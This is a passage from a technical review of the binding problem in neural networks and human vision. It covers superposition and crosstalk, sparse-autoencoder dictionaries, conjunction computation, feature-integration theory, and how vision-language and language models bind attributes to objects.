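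1. A wider layer has less crosstalk but does not recover lost pairings.
2. Features that often occur together have directions far apart, and features that rarely do can share one.
3. A list of single features shows what is present but not what goes with what.
4. A code that generalizes well is worse at telling several items apart.

### What extra width can repair

Evidence from large networks supports the effect of width on crosstalk. Since the squared overlap between random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore predicted in 2025 that a model's error should fall in proportion to 1/d when it stores many more features than it has dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, open language models came close to this, with error falling in proportion to 1/d^0.91 (plus or minus 0.04 in the exponent). The fit is suggestive, but the analysis treats individual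 tokens (words or pieces of words) as the features and examines only the final step that turns activity into predictions. Other mechanisms could produce a similar slope.

Crosstalk also makes information harder to read without necessarily destroying it. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of networks that stored the same features along different directions. Standard measures of similarity between the networks' raw activity fell towards zero as the layers became narrower. They then trained networks to recover the features from the activity, and the similarity of the recovered features stayed close to 1 as long as the width was above about k ln(m/k), where m is the number of features. Below that width, the features could not be recovered.

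If a layer represents only single features, two scenes with swapped colours produce the same activity in it, so widening the layer cannot recover which colour belongs to which shape. The empirical question is therefore whether trained networks represent only single features, which measures of crosstalk cannot answer. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, proposes that a model becomes worse at binding colours to shapes when the same neuron responds to "red" and to "square". It tests this by comparing how much pairs of features share neurons with how often the model's representation of an image lies nearest to the average for the wrong feature. A model could do perfectly on that test by always recognizing red and square, and still not represent which object is red.

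Shared neurons are not good evidence of crosstalk. If red is represented by (1, 1) and square by (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are orthogonal, so neither feature interferes with the other.

### Which features end up close together

Two features with overlapping directions interfere most when they are active together, so a network with more features than dimensions should give nearly perpendicular directions to features that often occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, one network stored two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, and all the features in a set were active or inactive together. The network gave each set ten nearly perpendicular directions, so almost all the overlap was between features of different sets. In another experiment, features that never occurred together ended up pointing in opposite directions, like the two features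 stored in one dimension.

This way of saving space depends on the training data. A network trained only on single objects never gets red and blue in the same input, so it may store them as opposite directions. When a red and a blue object appear in one scene, the two directions cancel and the network represents no colour. Vanegdom and colleagues claim that networks cannot combine concepts learned separately, which would be true of such a network.

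Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that real text complicates the prediction. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, they trained a network of the same kind on lists of which of 10,000 common words occurred in passages of Wikipedia. Words that often occurred together tended to have similar directions. "Christmas" lay near "December", and the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order.

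The overlap helps because it usually shifts readings in the right direction. If "December" is present, "Christmas" is more likely to be present too, so a slightly higher reading for "Christmas" is a reasonable guess. The clearest case was "Beatles", which the network could hardly reconstruct when it was the only active word. In real passages, the other words raised its reading enough for the network to explain more than half the word's variance, and the context improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the passages containing it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU usually suppressed the false reading.

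Overlapping directions also need smaller weights. A network that filters out errors needs a direction of about unit length for every feature, so its squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. In a network that exploits correlations, they can add up to only the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, that total is a tenth as large. Consistent with this, Prieto and colleagues found more clustering of related words when the layer was narrow or when training penalized large weights.

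One network with 800 dimensions used both strategies. The 522 most frequent words could be read with a weighted sum, and another 4,073 needed the nonlinear step. There was already a hint of this in the toy models, where correlated features that could not be perpendicular ended up side by side.

The prediction therefore holds for features that occur together and vary independently, like the colour and shape of an object, but not for features that predict one another. A network that relies on such correlations partly infers which features are present from what usually accompanies them, the same shortcut as labelling a square red because squares are usually red. This makes it less reliable on unusual combinations.

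### What a dictionary of features leaves out

Interpretability researchers try to recover the list of features from a network's activity. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns a dictionary of directions and describes each activity vector as a sum of a few of them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of these on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The training minimized

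(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (total strength of the active entries),

where λ sets how strongly the training favours short descriptions. The largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, although 65 per cent of them never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active for any one token. One entry responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to brain research or to tourist attractions.

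To check such labels, Templeton and colleagues had another model rate, from 0 to 3, how well the text that activated an entry matched the entry's description. This tests whether the described content is present, so entries for red and square could both get perfect scores without showing whether the square was red.

An entry for red squares can help only if the network's activity vector already contains information about which colour goes with which shape, because the autoencoder computes the strengths of its entries from that vector and cannot add information to it. Suppose the patterns for red, blue, square and circle have length 1, are perpendicular, and simply add. For a red square alone, the separate entries for red and square have a total strength of 2, while one entry pointing in the direction of red plus square needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. The training penalty on total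 strength therefore favours an entry for red squares even though the network has only added red to square.

If a blue circle is added, the activity can be described as "red square, blue circle" or as "red circle, blue square". Both descriptions fit perfectly and have the same total strength, 2√2, so the activity vector does not determine which is correct. An entry that responds to red squares is evidence of binding only if it does not respond to a red circle next to a blue square.

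A dictionary of single features can also miss pairings that the network does represent. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries left up to 35 per cent of the variance of the activity unexplained. If the part of a pattern specific to red squares is small, such as one unit with an activity of 0.1, leaving it out of the reconstruction adds only 0.01 to the squared error, so learning an entry for it would barely improve the reconstruction.

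Theory gives some reason to think that a network's true features form the natural dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that every activity vector is a sum of a few features and that the data contain a rich enough range of their combinations. It proves that any dictionary with fewer entries that still describes every case exactly must use twice as many entries for some case. So if a network has patterns for combinations that are not sums of simpler patterns, a shorter dictionary that leaves them out needs longer descriptions in some cases. But the theorem only compares dictionaries that describe the activity exactly, while real sparse autoencoders approximate it.

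### How cheaply a network can compute conjunctions

If a network needs conjunctions to represent pairings, the old objection that they require too many neurons applies again. With one neuron for each pair, 1,000 features need 499,500 neurons. Each neuron can compute the logical AND of its two features (1 if both are active, otherwise 0) as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a much more efficient method for inputs in which only a few features are active. They connect each neuron to a random selection of features and give it a bias of −1, so it responds only when at least two of its features are active. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both red and square gives the AND of those two features.

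Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each has a 5 per cent chance of being connected to any given feature. About 25 neurons are then connected to both red and square. If only red and square are active, all 25 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If red is active with three other features but without square, each of the 25 responds only to those of the three it is connected to, and the average is about 0.15. A threshold of 0.5 on the average nearly always separates the two cases. The same 10,000 neurons can be used for all 499,500 pairs of features.

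Hänni and colleagues prove that one layer can make the ANDs of all pairs of m features readable with a number of neurons that grows roughly as the square root of m, even if the features start out in superposition. Their abstract gives the larger figure of m^(2/3), which they also need for networks with many layers, where extra layers have to clean up the errors. For a million features, these formulas give 1,000 and 10,000 neurons, compared with 500 billion if each pair had its own neuron.

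These figures leave out logarithmic factors, which can be enormous. Shi and colleagues point out that one of them, for inputs that are not in superposition, is the eighth power of the logarithm of m. For a million features that is about 25 billion. The result shows that the number of neurons needed does not have to grow in proportion to the number of pairs, but it gives no useful estimate for a network of realistic size. The method also works only when few features are active. In the proof, the error grows as the square of the number of active features and shrinks only as the square root of the number of neurons, so doubling the active features takes about sixteen times as many neurons to keep the error the same.

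Like any conjunctive unit, one that computes the AND of red and square identifies a red square only if both inputs are tied to the same place or object. Feldman assumed inputs of that kind in estimating a trillion units. Hänni and colleagues extend their method to ANDs of more than two features, so a network processing a nearly empty scene could use far fewer units. But a natural scene has an intensity, a colour and a depth at almost every point, which is far from the sparse input the method needs.

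Computing conjunctions also requires a much wider network than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit that a network able to compute any chosen list of n ANDs needs a width of at least about √n, if its depth and numerical precision are fixed. Storing the results takes a width that grows only as the logarithm of n. The difference arises because the weights must specify which ANDs to compute, so the limit doesn't apply to a network that computes the AND of every possible pair.

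It is less clear that training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over networks that had to apply ReLU separately to 100 features with only 50 neurons. In 2025, Braun and colleagues reported that a trained network beat one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues later traced the advantage to a side effect of the design, which slightly mixed the features in the target output, and found that it disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then showed that the outcome depended on how training measured error. With squared error, the network again handled half the features. With higher powers, which penalize large errors more, it handled all of them, and with the fourth power it used five to seven of the 50 neurons for each feature.

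Finding a conjunction in a network's activity is weak evidence that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs readable. A readout trained to detect "red and square" may therefore succeed on a network that has learned nothing about red squares.

### Generalizing and telling items apart

The overlap between patterns that lets a network generalize also makes the patterns easier to confuse. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, derive exact formulas for this tradeoff in two tasks. In both, a model sees n items and then a probe. In the similarity task, the probe is new and the model must pick the item closest to it. In the identification task, the probe is one of the n items and the model must pick that item.

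In the simplest version, the model treats two items as similar if they are within a certain distance of each other, and cannot compare them otherwise. Let b be the share of all possible items within that distance of the probe. With two items, the model solves the similarity task whenever exactly one item is in range, which happens with probability 2b(1 − b), and otherwise guesses. Its accuracy is therefore

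½ + b − b².

In the identification task, the correct item is always in range. The other is too with probability b, and then the model has to guess, so its accuracy is

1 − b/2.

A model with a very small range identifies items perfectly but is at chance on similarity. Widening the range until b is one half raises similarity to its maximum of 75 per cent and lowers identification to 75 per cent. With n items, the accuracy of identification is

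(1 − (1 − b)ⁿ) / (nb).

| Items | b = 0.1 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 75% |
| 4 | 86% | 47% |
| 8 | 71% | 25% |
| 16 | 51% | 12% |

For large n, accuracy falls in proportion to 1/n. Nurisso and colleagues suggest that this explains why people and large models do badly with many objects at once.

They call the curve relating the two accuracies universal, but it depends on the all-or-nothing measure of similarity. When similarity fades steadily with distance on a circle of items, their formulas give accuracies of about 80 per cent for similarity and 85 per cent for identification at b = 0.5, better than the all-or-nothing model on both. A trade-off remains, but its severity depends on how sharply the model can distinguish an exact match from a near one.

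Nurisso and colleagues trained a small network like those in *Toy Models of Superposition* on 50 items arranged in a circle, with ten hidden dimensions. When they trained it only to reconstruct its input, identification improved but similarity did not. When they trained it on similarity, both improved at first, but further training traded similarity for identification, roughly along the curve for fading similarity. They also trained an image classifier on photographs of birds, either to recognize the species or to judge which of two species was the closer evolutionary relative. The more weight the training gave to relatedness, the worse the classifier became at recognizing species.

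The tests on language and vision-language models are weaker evidence for the trade-off because they do not measure how identification changes as the number of items grows. Three language models had to pick which of two people was born closer to a given year, and they became less accurate as that year moved further from both birth dates. Two vision-language models had to pick which of four shapes was nearest to a red cross, with similar results. These tests support the assumption that models compare distant items poorly.

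The theory also treats each item as a single point with no parts. Nurisso and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it excludes the objects that caused the superposition catastrophe. An additive code also gives a 1/n law. If n objects have n different colours and n different shapes, and a network has only the sum of their features, it can only guess the shape of the red object and will be right one time in n. A sharper measure of similarity reduces confusion between similar items, but it cannot recover a pairing that the sum has lost. When a vision model gets worse as a scene fills up, the decline alone does not show whether the model is confusing similar items or has lost the pairings.

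## Attention to one object at a time, in people and in vision models

Attending to one object at a time avoids the superposition catastrophe because the objects' patterns are never added together. A network that attends first to a red square and then to a blue circle uses all its units for each. Temporal synchrony also separates objects in time, but only by a few milliseconds within each cycle. Attention stays on an object long enough for ordinary firing rates to represent it, so the receiving cells don't need to be especially sensitive to timing.

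Attending to one object at a time takes time, and the system must pick out an object's features before it knows what the object is. Rosenblatt's feedback network could do this only for objects it had already learned. Most later theories select by place. The features at one place usually belong to one object, so a system can keep them together by letting through only the signals from that place. An earlier stage must therefore record where each colour and shape is. That stage preserves the pairings, and the system loses them only if later units pool signals from many places.

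The review *Visual attention* describes this kind of selection in V4, an area of the monkey's visual cortex. A V4 cell can have two objects in its receptive field, the region of the scene to which it responds. If one of them is a red vertical bar and the monkey is searching for that bar, the cell responds at a high rate, as if the bar were the only object there.

### Features first, objects afterwards

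*A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) proposes that people join the features of an object by attending to its location. In this theory, the visual system first registers simple features such as colour and orientation automatically, in separate representations, across the whole visual field at once. People identify objects later, using focused attention, which moves from place to place and joins the features at each one. The joined features stay together in memory, but can separate again as the memory fades.

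Treisman and Gelade thought that people still see coloured shapes where they are not attending, because unattended features also combine before they reach awareness. How those features combine, however, depends on expectation or chance. Past experience makes people unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky, for example. A network that labels squares red because squares are usually red relies on past experience in the same way.

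They first tested the theory with visual search. Six people looked at cards showing 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters and pressed one key if they found a target and another if they did not. The other letters were always brown Ts and green Xs. In one condition the target was a green T, which shared its colour with the Xs and its shape with the Ts, so only the combination identified it. In the other condition the target was any blue letter or any S, so a single feature was enough to identify it.

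The time to find a green T rose linearly with the number of letters, at a scanning rate of about 60 milliseconds per letter. If people check letters one at a time and stop when they find the target, they check all n letters when there is no target and (n + 1)/2 on average when there is one. Search time should then rise half as fast when the target is present, and the measured ratio was 0.43. When a single feature identified the target, as with a blue letter or an S, each extra letter added only 3.1 milliseconds.

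The straight line is good evidence that combinations are harder to find than features, but weaker evidence that people check letters strictly one by one. A system that processes all the letters at once, but more slowly when there are more of them, could produce a similar line. In guided search, a later extension of the theory, features also direct attention. Someone looking for a green T can skip the brown letters, which halves the number to check.

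If features are not tied to locations until attention arrives, people should also sometimes detect a feature without knowing where it is, but they should never correctly identify a combination of features without knowing its location, because they must attend to that location to combine them.

### Colours on the wrong letters

The theory predicts that people who cannot attend to each object will see combinations of features that are not there. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt tested this in 1982 by briefly showing people a row of three coloured letters with a black digit at each end. People had to report the digits first, which kept their attention occupied, and then the position, colour and identity of the letters.

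In an illusory conjunction, a person gives a letter the colour of another letter on the card. In a feature error, the person reports a colour that was not on the card. Comparing how often the two errors occur helps to separate real miscombinations from guesses. Suppose letters come in five colours and a card shows three of them. Someone who saw a letter's shape but missed its colour has four wrong colours to guess from, two on the other letters and two absent from the card. Pure guessing would therefore produce as many feature errors as illusory conjunctions.

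Treisman and Schmidt found that people made more illusory conjunctions than feature errors when the task loaded attention, but not when it didn't. This answers Feldman's doubt about whether people make the errors that distributed codes predict, since they do make them with colours and letters, at least when the display is brief and they have something else to do.

It is less certain that a lack of attention causes the errors. *Illusory conjunctions*, a later study, points out that the 1982 conditions also differed in how long the letters were visible, how sure people were of where to look and how soon they could report. *Demystifying visual awareness* suggests that people may make the errors because identifying letters and digits in one glance is too complex a task. Treisman and Schmidt adjusted the display time so that the task was neither trivial nor impossible, and at that level of difficulty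 people make the most obvious errors, such as swapping positions or colours. Blurred peripheral vision cannot explain the errors, because the letters appeared at the centre of gaze, where vision is sharpest.

*The eye that binds* has better evidence that the errors are misperceptions. In three different tests, most participants made more conjunction errors than other errors, although individuals varied greatly. In one test, people reported the identity and colour of two letters, usually starting with the left one. They were more accurate and more confident about the left letter, yet made more conjunction errors on it. If the errors were guesses, they should have been more common for the letter people were less sure of.

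Treisman and Schmidt found that the distance between letters made little difference to how often their colours were swapped, which fits the idea that unattended features have no position. Later studies have generally found that nearby letters swap colours more often. This suggests that unattended features keep a rough position, and that errors arise when two positions are too close to tell apart. If so, the system loses some precision about position, which is a form of crosstalk, but does not entirely lose the pairing of colour and letter.

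### Whether the brain has a binding problem at all

Some researchers think the brain has no general binding problem. In 1999 Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio argued that claims about the weakness of simple feedforward models of vision were unsubstantiated. Their model alternates two kinds of layer. Units in the first kind of layer respond to a particular arrangement of inputs, such as two edges meeting at an angle. Units in the second take the strongest response among units that prefer the same arrangement at different places. Because these units take the maximum and not the sum, a second object elsewhere in the scene does not change their response unless it matches the arrangement better than the first. Riesenhuber and Poggio showed that such a network could recognize objects in cluttered scenes without synchrony or attention.

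This is conjunctive coding with overlapping combinations, computed before pooling, and it has the same limits as the units for pairs of letters. A network that pools small arrangements over the whole image can confuse different scenes made of the same arrangements, although these confusions may be rare enough that the network can still name familiar objects.

In 2012 Vincent Di Lollo called the feature-binding problem ill-posed. The problem seemed to depend on separate modules for colour, shape and motion, but cells in the visual cortex often respond to several of these at once, which leaves less to bind. Jeremy Wolfe, who developed guided search, replied in *The binding problem lives on* (2012), and Di Lollo answered in the same issue. The main difficulty for Di Lollo's position is that people can see combinations of features they have never met before, and the brain is unlikely to have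 cells prepared for these. Illusory conjunctions are a second difficulty, because colours and shapes should not be swapped between objects if the same cells code both.

Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, present more recent evidence against separate modules. Imaging of the ferret's visual cortex, for example, showed that different combinations of orientation, length, direction and speed could activate the same cells. Large studies of brain damage have not found reliable links between particular visual deficits and the areas supposedly responsible. They suggest that the cortex represents patterns of features that naturally occur together, and that the binding problem may be an artifact of theory. They also argue that deep neural networks see well without separating features and binding them again.

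The evidence against modules is strong, but the superposition argument doesn't depend on them. It applies to any layer in which an object's pattern is the sum of its features' patterns, and such a layer loses the pairings between features even if every cell responds to both colour and shape. Natural co-occurrence also helps little with Scholte and de Haan's own example of a red car and a blue bicycle, since cars and bicycles come in both colours.

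Binding can fail outside the laboratory, as it did in a patient known as R.M., who had damage to both parietal lobes. Stacia Friedman-Hill, Lynn Robertson and Treisman reported in 1995 that R.M. attached colours to the wrong shapes even when looking freely for several seconds. R.M. also could not judge where objects were. If location binds features together, one would expect the two deficits to occur together.

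### A slot for each object

Artificial networks can also separate objects without taking them in turn. In slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, each object gets a vector of its own, called a slot. A first network turns the image into one vector for each position. The slots start as random vectors, and the following steps then repeat, usually about three times:

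1. The network scores how well each position matches each slot.
2. It turns the scores at each position into shares that add up to 1 across the slots, so that the slots compete for positions.
3. It updates each slot from the average of the positions' vectors, weighted by the slot's shares.

If a position scores 2 for one slot and 0 for another, a softmax assigns 88 per cent of the position to the first slot and 12 per cent to the second. The first slot then moves closer to that position's features, which raises its score there in the next round. Small initial differences therefore grow until each slot represents one region. For a red square and a blue circle, one slot ends up with the features of the square and the other with those of the circle.

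Slots are separate blocks of units, with the same weights in every block, that keep the features of different objects apart. They keep all the objects available at once, which makes comparing them easier than in a system that attends to one object at a time. But the number of slots limits the number of objects, and if two objects end up in one slot, their features add and the slot no longer represents which features belong to which object.

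### One summary vector or a vector for each patch

Most current vision models are vision transformers. They have no slots, but they represent different places in the image separately, by cutting it into square patches and giving each patch its own vector, called a token. Attention layers then pass information between the tokens. Many of these models add one more token that summarizes the whole image.

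Huang and colleagues applied their measures of binding information to both kinds of token in DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained without labels. Each image contained 18 coloured shapes, drawn from the 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes. These colours and shapes varied from image to image. Identifying the objects in an image took 39.9 bits, of which only 7.0 were for identifying its colours and shapes. The researchers trained several readouts to recover the objects and tested them on combinations not seen in training.

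| Readout | Tokens it reads | Information recovered, out of 39.9 bits | Share recovered beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Summary token | 5.7 | 0.8% |
| Products of pairs of activities | Summary token | 17.9 | 37.9% |
| Four-layer network | Summary token | 19.4 | 42.4% |
| Attention, then products | All image tokens | 36.8 | 94.1% |

The summary token held less than half of the binding information, while the image tokens together held nearly all of it. A weighted sum could recover almost no pairings of colour and shape from the summary token. A readout that used products did much better, even when Huang and colleagues built the readout for each object from one part for its colour and another for its shape. This resembles role-filler binding.

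The summary token's score of 42 per cent does not on its own prove that the token holds any pairings, because this measure also gives credit for counts. With 18 of 36 combinations present, there are about 9 billion possible scenes, or 33 bits. Knowing the totals for every colour and every shape would supply roughly 21 of those bits, or 64 per cent, which is more than the token scored. The poor result of the weighted sum suggests that the token doesn't hold the totals in a simple form. The image tokens score far above what totals could explain, so they must hold pairings.

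The readout that worked best on the image tokens also selected one object at a time. It had a separate query for each possible object, and when that object was in the image, the query nearly always put most of its weight on the right patch. Pairings can therefore be present in a model that cannot use them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their readouts measure what information can be recovered, and that a model's own later layers may not be able to use that information.

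Pooled codes held less binding information when objects hid one another more or when images were smaller. Huang and colleagues joined the summary token to the average of the image tokens and tested scenes of simple solids from different camera heights. The share of binding information recovered beyond features fell from 58.7 per cent with the highest camera to 45.0 per cent with the lowest, where objects hid one another most. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, improved its score on coloured shapes from 47.7 to 56.4 per cent when the input grew from 224 to 336 pixels across.

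CLIP compares a single vector for the image with a single vector for the text, so it can lose track of which features belong to which object. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* illustrates this with an image of a red square and a green circle. When the text was "a green square", a map of the regions that most influenced CLIP's match highlighted both objects, since each has one of the two features. The same study also examined 24,576 neurons in CLIP and 500 simple images. One neuron in the sixteenth layer responded most to circles, squares and pink things. Pairs of features that shared more neurons had closer average image vectors and were misclassified more often, but the relationship was weak, and it concerns crosstalk rather than the mistaken match.

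### Errors in models that read every patch

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, usually pass all the image tokens to a language model. Even if those tokens encode nearly all the pairings of colour and shape, the model can still attach colours to the wrong shapes.

In 2024 Declan Campbell and colleagues documented this in commercial vision-language models. As Huang and colleagues summarize the result, the accuracy of a model's description fell steadily as a scene contained more groups of three objects that share features. A red square, a red circle and a blue square form such a group. In an additive code,

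(r + s) + (r + c) + (b + s) = 2(r + s) + (b + c),

so these objects have the same sum as two red squares and a blue circle. Campbell and colleagues found similar declines in counting, visual search and reasoning by analogy.

The sharing of features does not show where in the model the error occurs, because a readout that confuses similar objects would also have trouble with these groups. A test by Zhang and colleagues, also from 2024, gives better evidence. They asked vision-language models to describe one cell of a grid of figures, and the models sometimes combined parts of neighbouring cells into one figure. These errors became much rarer when the researchers cut the grid into separate images, so the models could process each figure well enough but did not keep the figures apart.

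Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, studied how three models with published weights (Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B) represent single objects. For each of 36 coloured shapes, they averaged the relevant image tokens over many positions and subtracted the overall average to get a "concept vector" for that object. Objects that shared a colour or a shape had similar vectors, and the degree of similarity depended mainly on whether they shared a feature rather than which one, as expected from an additive code.

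Savietto and colleagues tested whether the models used these vectors by editing the models' activity. For each token, they measured how much of one concept's vector it contained and replaced that with the same amount of another concept's vector. Swapping colour vectors taken from synthetic images changed the colour that the models reported for objects in real photographs in 85 to 96 per cent of cases. Swapping whole objects worked less often, succeeding 78 per cent of the time for Qwen, 75 per cent for Gemma and 36 per cent for InternVL. To succeed, the model had to report the new object, stop reporting the old one and leave its report of a third object unchanged.

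They then gave the models a search task like Treisman and Gelade's, with 2 to 40 coloured shapes in each image. They grouped the trials by how similar the target's vector was to the closest vector among the other objects, and found that accuracy fell as this similarity rose.

| Model | Correlation with accuracy, target present | Correlation with accuracy, target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −0.90 | −0.83 |
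| InternVL | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Gemma | −0.97 | −0.69 |

Objects similar to the target made the models miss it when it was present and report it when it was absent. For example, a model asked about a purple heart could wrongly answer yes when shown a purple star and a blue heart.

These correlations overstate the strength of the evidence. Savietto and colleagues calculated them from group averages, which hide most of the variation between trials. A scene with 40 objects is also more likely than a scene with two to contain one similar to the target, so part of the effect may come from the number of objects. Because the similarities fall into distinct clusters, the measure mostly reflects whether some other object shares a feature with the target.

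A second task tests the geometry more directly. The models saw 4 to 12 coloured squares and had to pick the one closest to a given colour. Savietto and colleagues predicted each model's confidence in its answer from the distance between the colours on a standard colour wheel or from the similarity between the model's own colour vectors. Vector similarity predicted confidence better, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 against 0.60 to 0.66 for the colour wheel. The task involves no shapes, so this is crosstalk between similar colours and cannot be a lost pairing of colour and shape.

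Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, also compared the code for single objects with two ideal codes. They used 16 coloured letters, each shown alone at 81 positions. In the ideal compositional code, objects that share one feature are partly similar. In the ideal conjunctive code, every object is equally unlike all the others. The similarities between objects in Qwen2.5-VL correlated at 0.93 with the compositional ideal and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. The second correlation need not mean that the code is partly conjunctive, because the two ideals are correlated with each other. If objects that share one feature have a similarity of one half, a perfectly compositional code would also correlate at 0.63 with the conjunctive ideal.

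An additive code for each object can preserve every pairing of features, as long as different objects stay on different tokens. The pairings can still be lost when the language model reads those tokens. Haputhanthri and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL images with 50 letters, one of them the target. About a third of the others shared the target's colour, a third shared its shape and a third shared neither. The model's attention went mainly to letters that shared one feature with the target.

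A small calculation shows why this happens. Suppose the model looks for a green T, and a token scores one point for green and one for T. The target scores 2, the 32 letters that share one feature with it score 1, and the other 17 score 0. After a softmax, the target gets only 7 per cent of the attention, and those 32 letters get 78 per cent between them. The attention-weighted sum therefore mixes green from the green Ls with T from the red Ts, and can look like a green T even when there is none. Each token pairs a colour with a letter, but summing over several tokens loses the pairings. If the scores were five times as large, the target would get 82 per cent of the attention, and the model would read out nearly that object alone.

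Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, traced how another small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, picks out the right object. They showed it a grid of coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one, and asked it to describe the remaining object. In the middle layers, the activity at the end of the caption mainly reflected the position of the missing object. In later layers it reflected that object's colour and shape. The model therefore first finds the object's position and then uses it to retrieve the object's features.

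To test whether the model uses position to find an object, Assouel and colleagues showed it four objects in a grid and asked for the colour of one. They estimated the average difference between two positions in the vectors that attention uses to find a token, then added or subtracted it to swap the two objects' positions in those vectors. In the layers that fetch features, this made the model give the other object's colour with an efficacy of 93 to 99 per cent. The swap worked for objects with different features, so the model uses position as a label that doesn't depend on which object is there.

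Labels of this kind weakened when objects shared features. In one condition, every object had its own colour and shape, or nearly so. In the other, the objects were all the combinations of a few colours and shapes.

| Grid | Few shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, with repaired position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

For the last column, Assouel and colleagues replaced the activity at the end of the caption in one middle layer with its average over the easier images where the missing object was in the same position. This recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that the model often attended to the wrong position.

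The task also shows that these errors need not come from lost pairings. The caption names all the objects except one, so subtracting the caption's colours and shapes from the totals in the image leaves the colour and shape of the missing object. A code that had lost every pairing could still give the right answer if it kept accurate totals, so the task does not strictly require binding. The images contained what the model needed, but it failed because it lacked a good readout.

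Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier with 7 to 12 billion parameters and published weights, because researchers need access to a model's activity to edit it. None tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the error rates should not be used as estimates for those models. The mechanism may carry over better than the error rates, because any model that reads many tokens in one step before answering can mix up objects, though a model that examines the objects one at a time can avoid this.

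### Training a model to point

Haputhanthri and colleagues tested serial attention as a remedy by training models to point to objects. Before answering, the model writes the coordinates of each object, followed by its shape and colour. When asked whether there is a grey F, it goes through the letters in order and stops when it finds one. Treisman and Gelade attributed the same kind of search to people.

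They first examined Molmo-7B, whose developers had already trained it to point. When Molmo counted objects in photographs, its attention settled on one object after another, close to the coordinates it was writing, although nobody had trained its attention to do so. The match was closest in layer 19. Replacing the attention for one object with the attention for another changed the coordinates that Molmo wrote, and a few attention units in that layer produced most of this effect. Molmo also tracked its progress. When the researchers moved its attention forward to a later object, Molmo continued from there, but when they moved its attention back to an object it had already counted, Molmo did not start again from that point.

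To test whether pointing helps, researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 search images of 50 letters each, one to answer directly and the other to point first. Both were almost perfect when there was one target. Adding more copies of the target should make the task easier, but only the version that pointed still did well, so the direct version had probably learned a statistical shortcut rather than how to search. Similarly, when the models learned to count 6 to 10 objects and then had to count 11 to 15, the direct version's accuracy fell to zero, while the version that pointed continued to do well.

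The coordinates seem to matter more than the extra text. Haputhanthri and colleagues also tried having the model write dots in place of coordinates, or describe each object before giving its position. Accuracy was highest when the coordinates came immediately before the description. Writing the position first can direct the model's attention to one place, where it then reads the colour and shape. If the description comes first, the model has to read the features before it has selected the object.

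The search results are better evidence about binding than the counting results, because counting requires a model to keep objects apart but not to match colours to shapes. Both versions counted objects in real photographs poorly, even for numbers they had trained on, although the version that pointed generalized better. The training used written lists of coordinates for particular tasks, and such lists would be hard to produce for everything people ask about images. Haputhanthri and colleagues suggest that pointing might be taught more generally with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers without showing it the steps.

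## How language models keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity

In a 2020 survey, Greff and colleagues argued that the binding problem affects far more than the processing of crowded images. They blamed it for neural networks' general tendency to learn surface statistics and then fail on new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a network that learned to play the video game Breakout failed when the paddle was in a slightly different place. In an ordinary network, the architecture and weights largely determine which signals go where, and both are fixed after training, so the network can't reroute signals to suit its current input.

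A language model has to work out which attribute belongs to which entity in each text it reads. One text says that Alice has a dog and Bob has a cat, and the next says the reverse. The weights cannot store either pairing in advance, so the model has to hold it in its activations.

### A vector for every token

Language models are transformers, which give each token of a text its own activity vector, and so a separate block of units. The superposition catastrophe depends on items sharing units, which these tokens do not. Transformers largely avoid the usual drawbacks of separate blocks because they add a vector for each new token, up to the longest text they can handle, and apply the same weights to every vector.

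Attention then picks among the vectors. The weights that compute the queries and keys are fixed, but how well a query matches a key depends on the text, so the routing also varies with the text. Greff and colleagues had already listed attention-based models among the systems that keep objects in separate slots, and called attention "a kind of soft variable binding".

Keeping tokens separate prevents red from mixing with circle in "The square is red. The circle is blue", but it does not by itself connect red with square. Because the model processes text from left to right, the vector for "red" can include information about the square, but the vector for "square" cannot include information about its color.

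### Tags that link an entity to its attribute

Feng and Steinhardt's *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposed that models link entities to their attributes with tags called binding IDs. Their main task gave the model a text saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. On their account, the model adds one tag to the vectors for Alice and France and another to those for Bob and Thailand. To answer, it finds Bob's tag, looks for the country with the same tag and names that country's capital.

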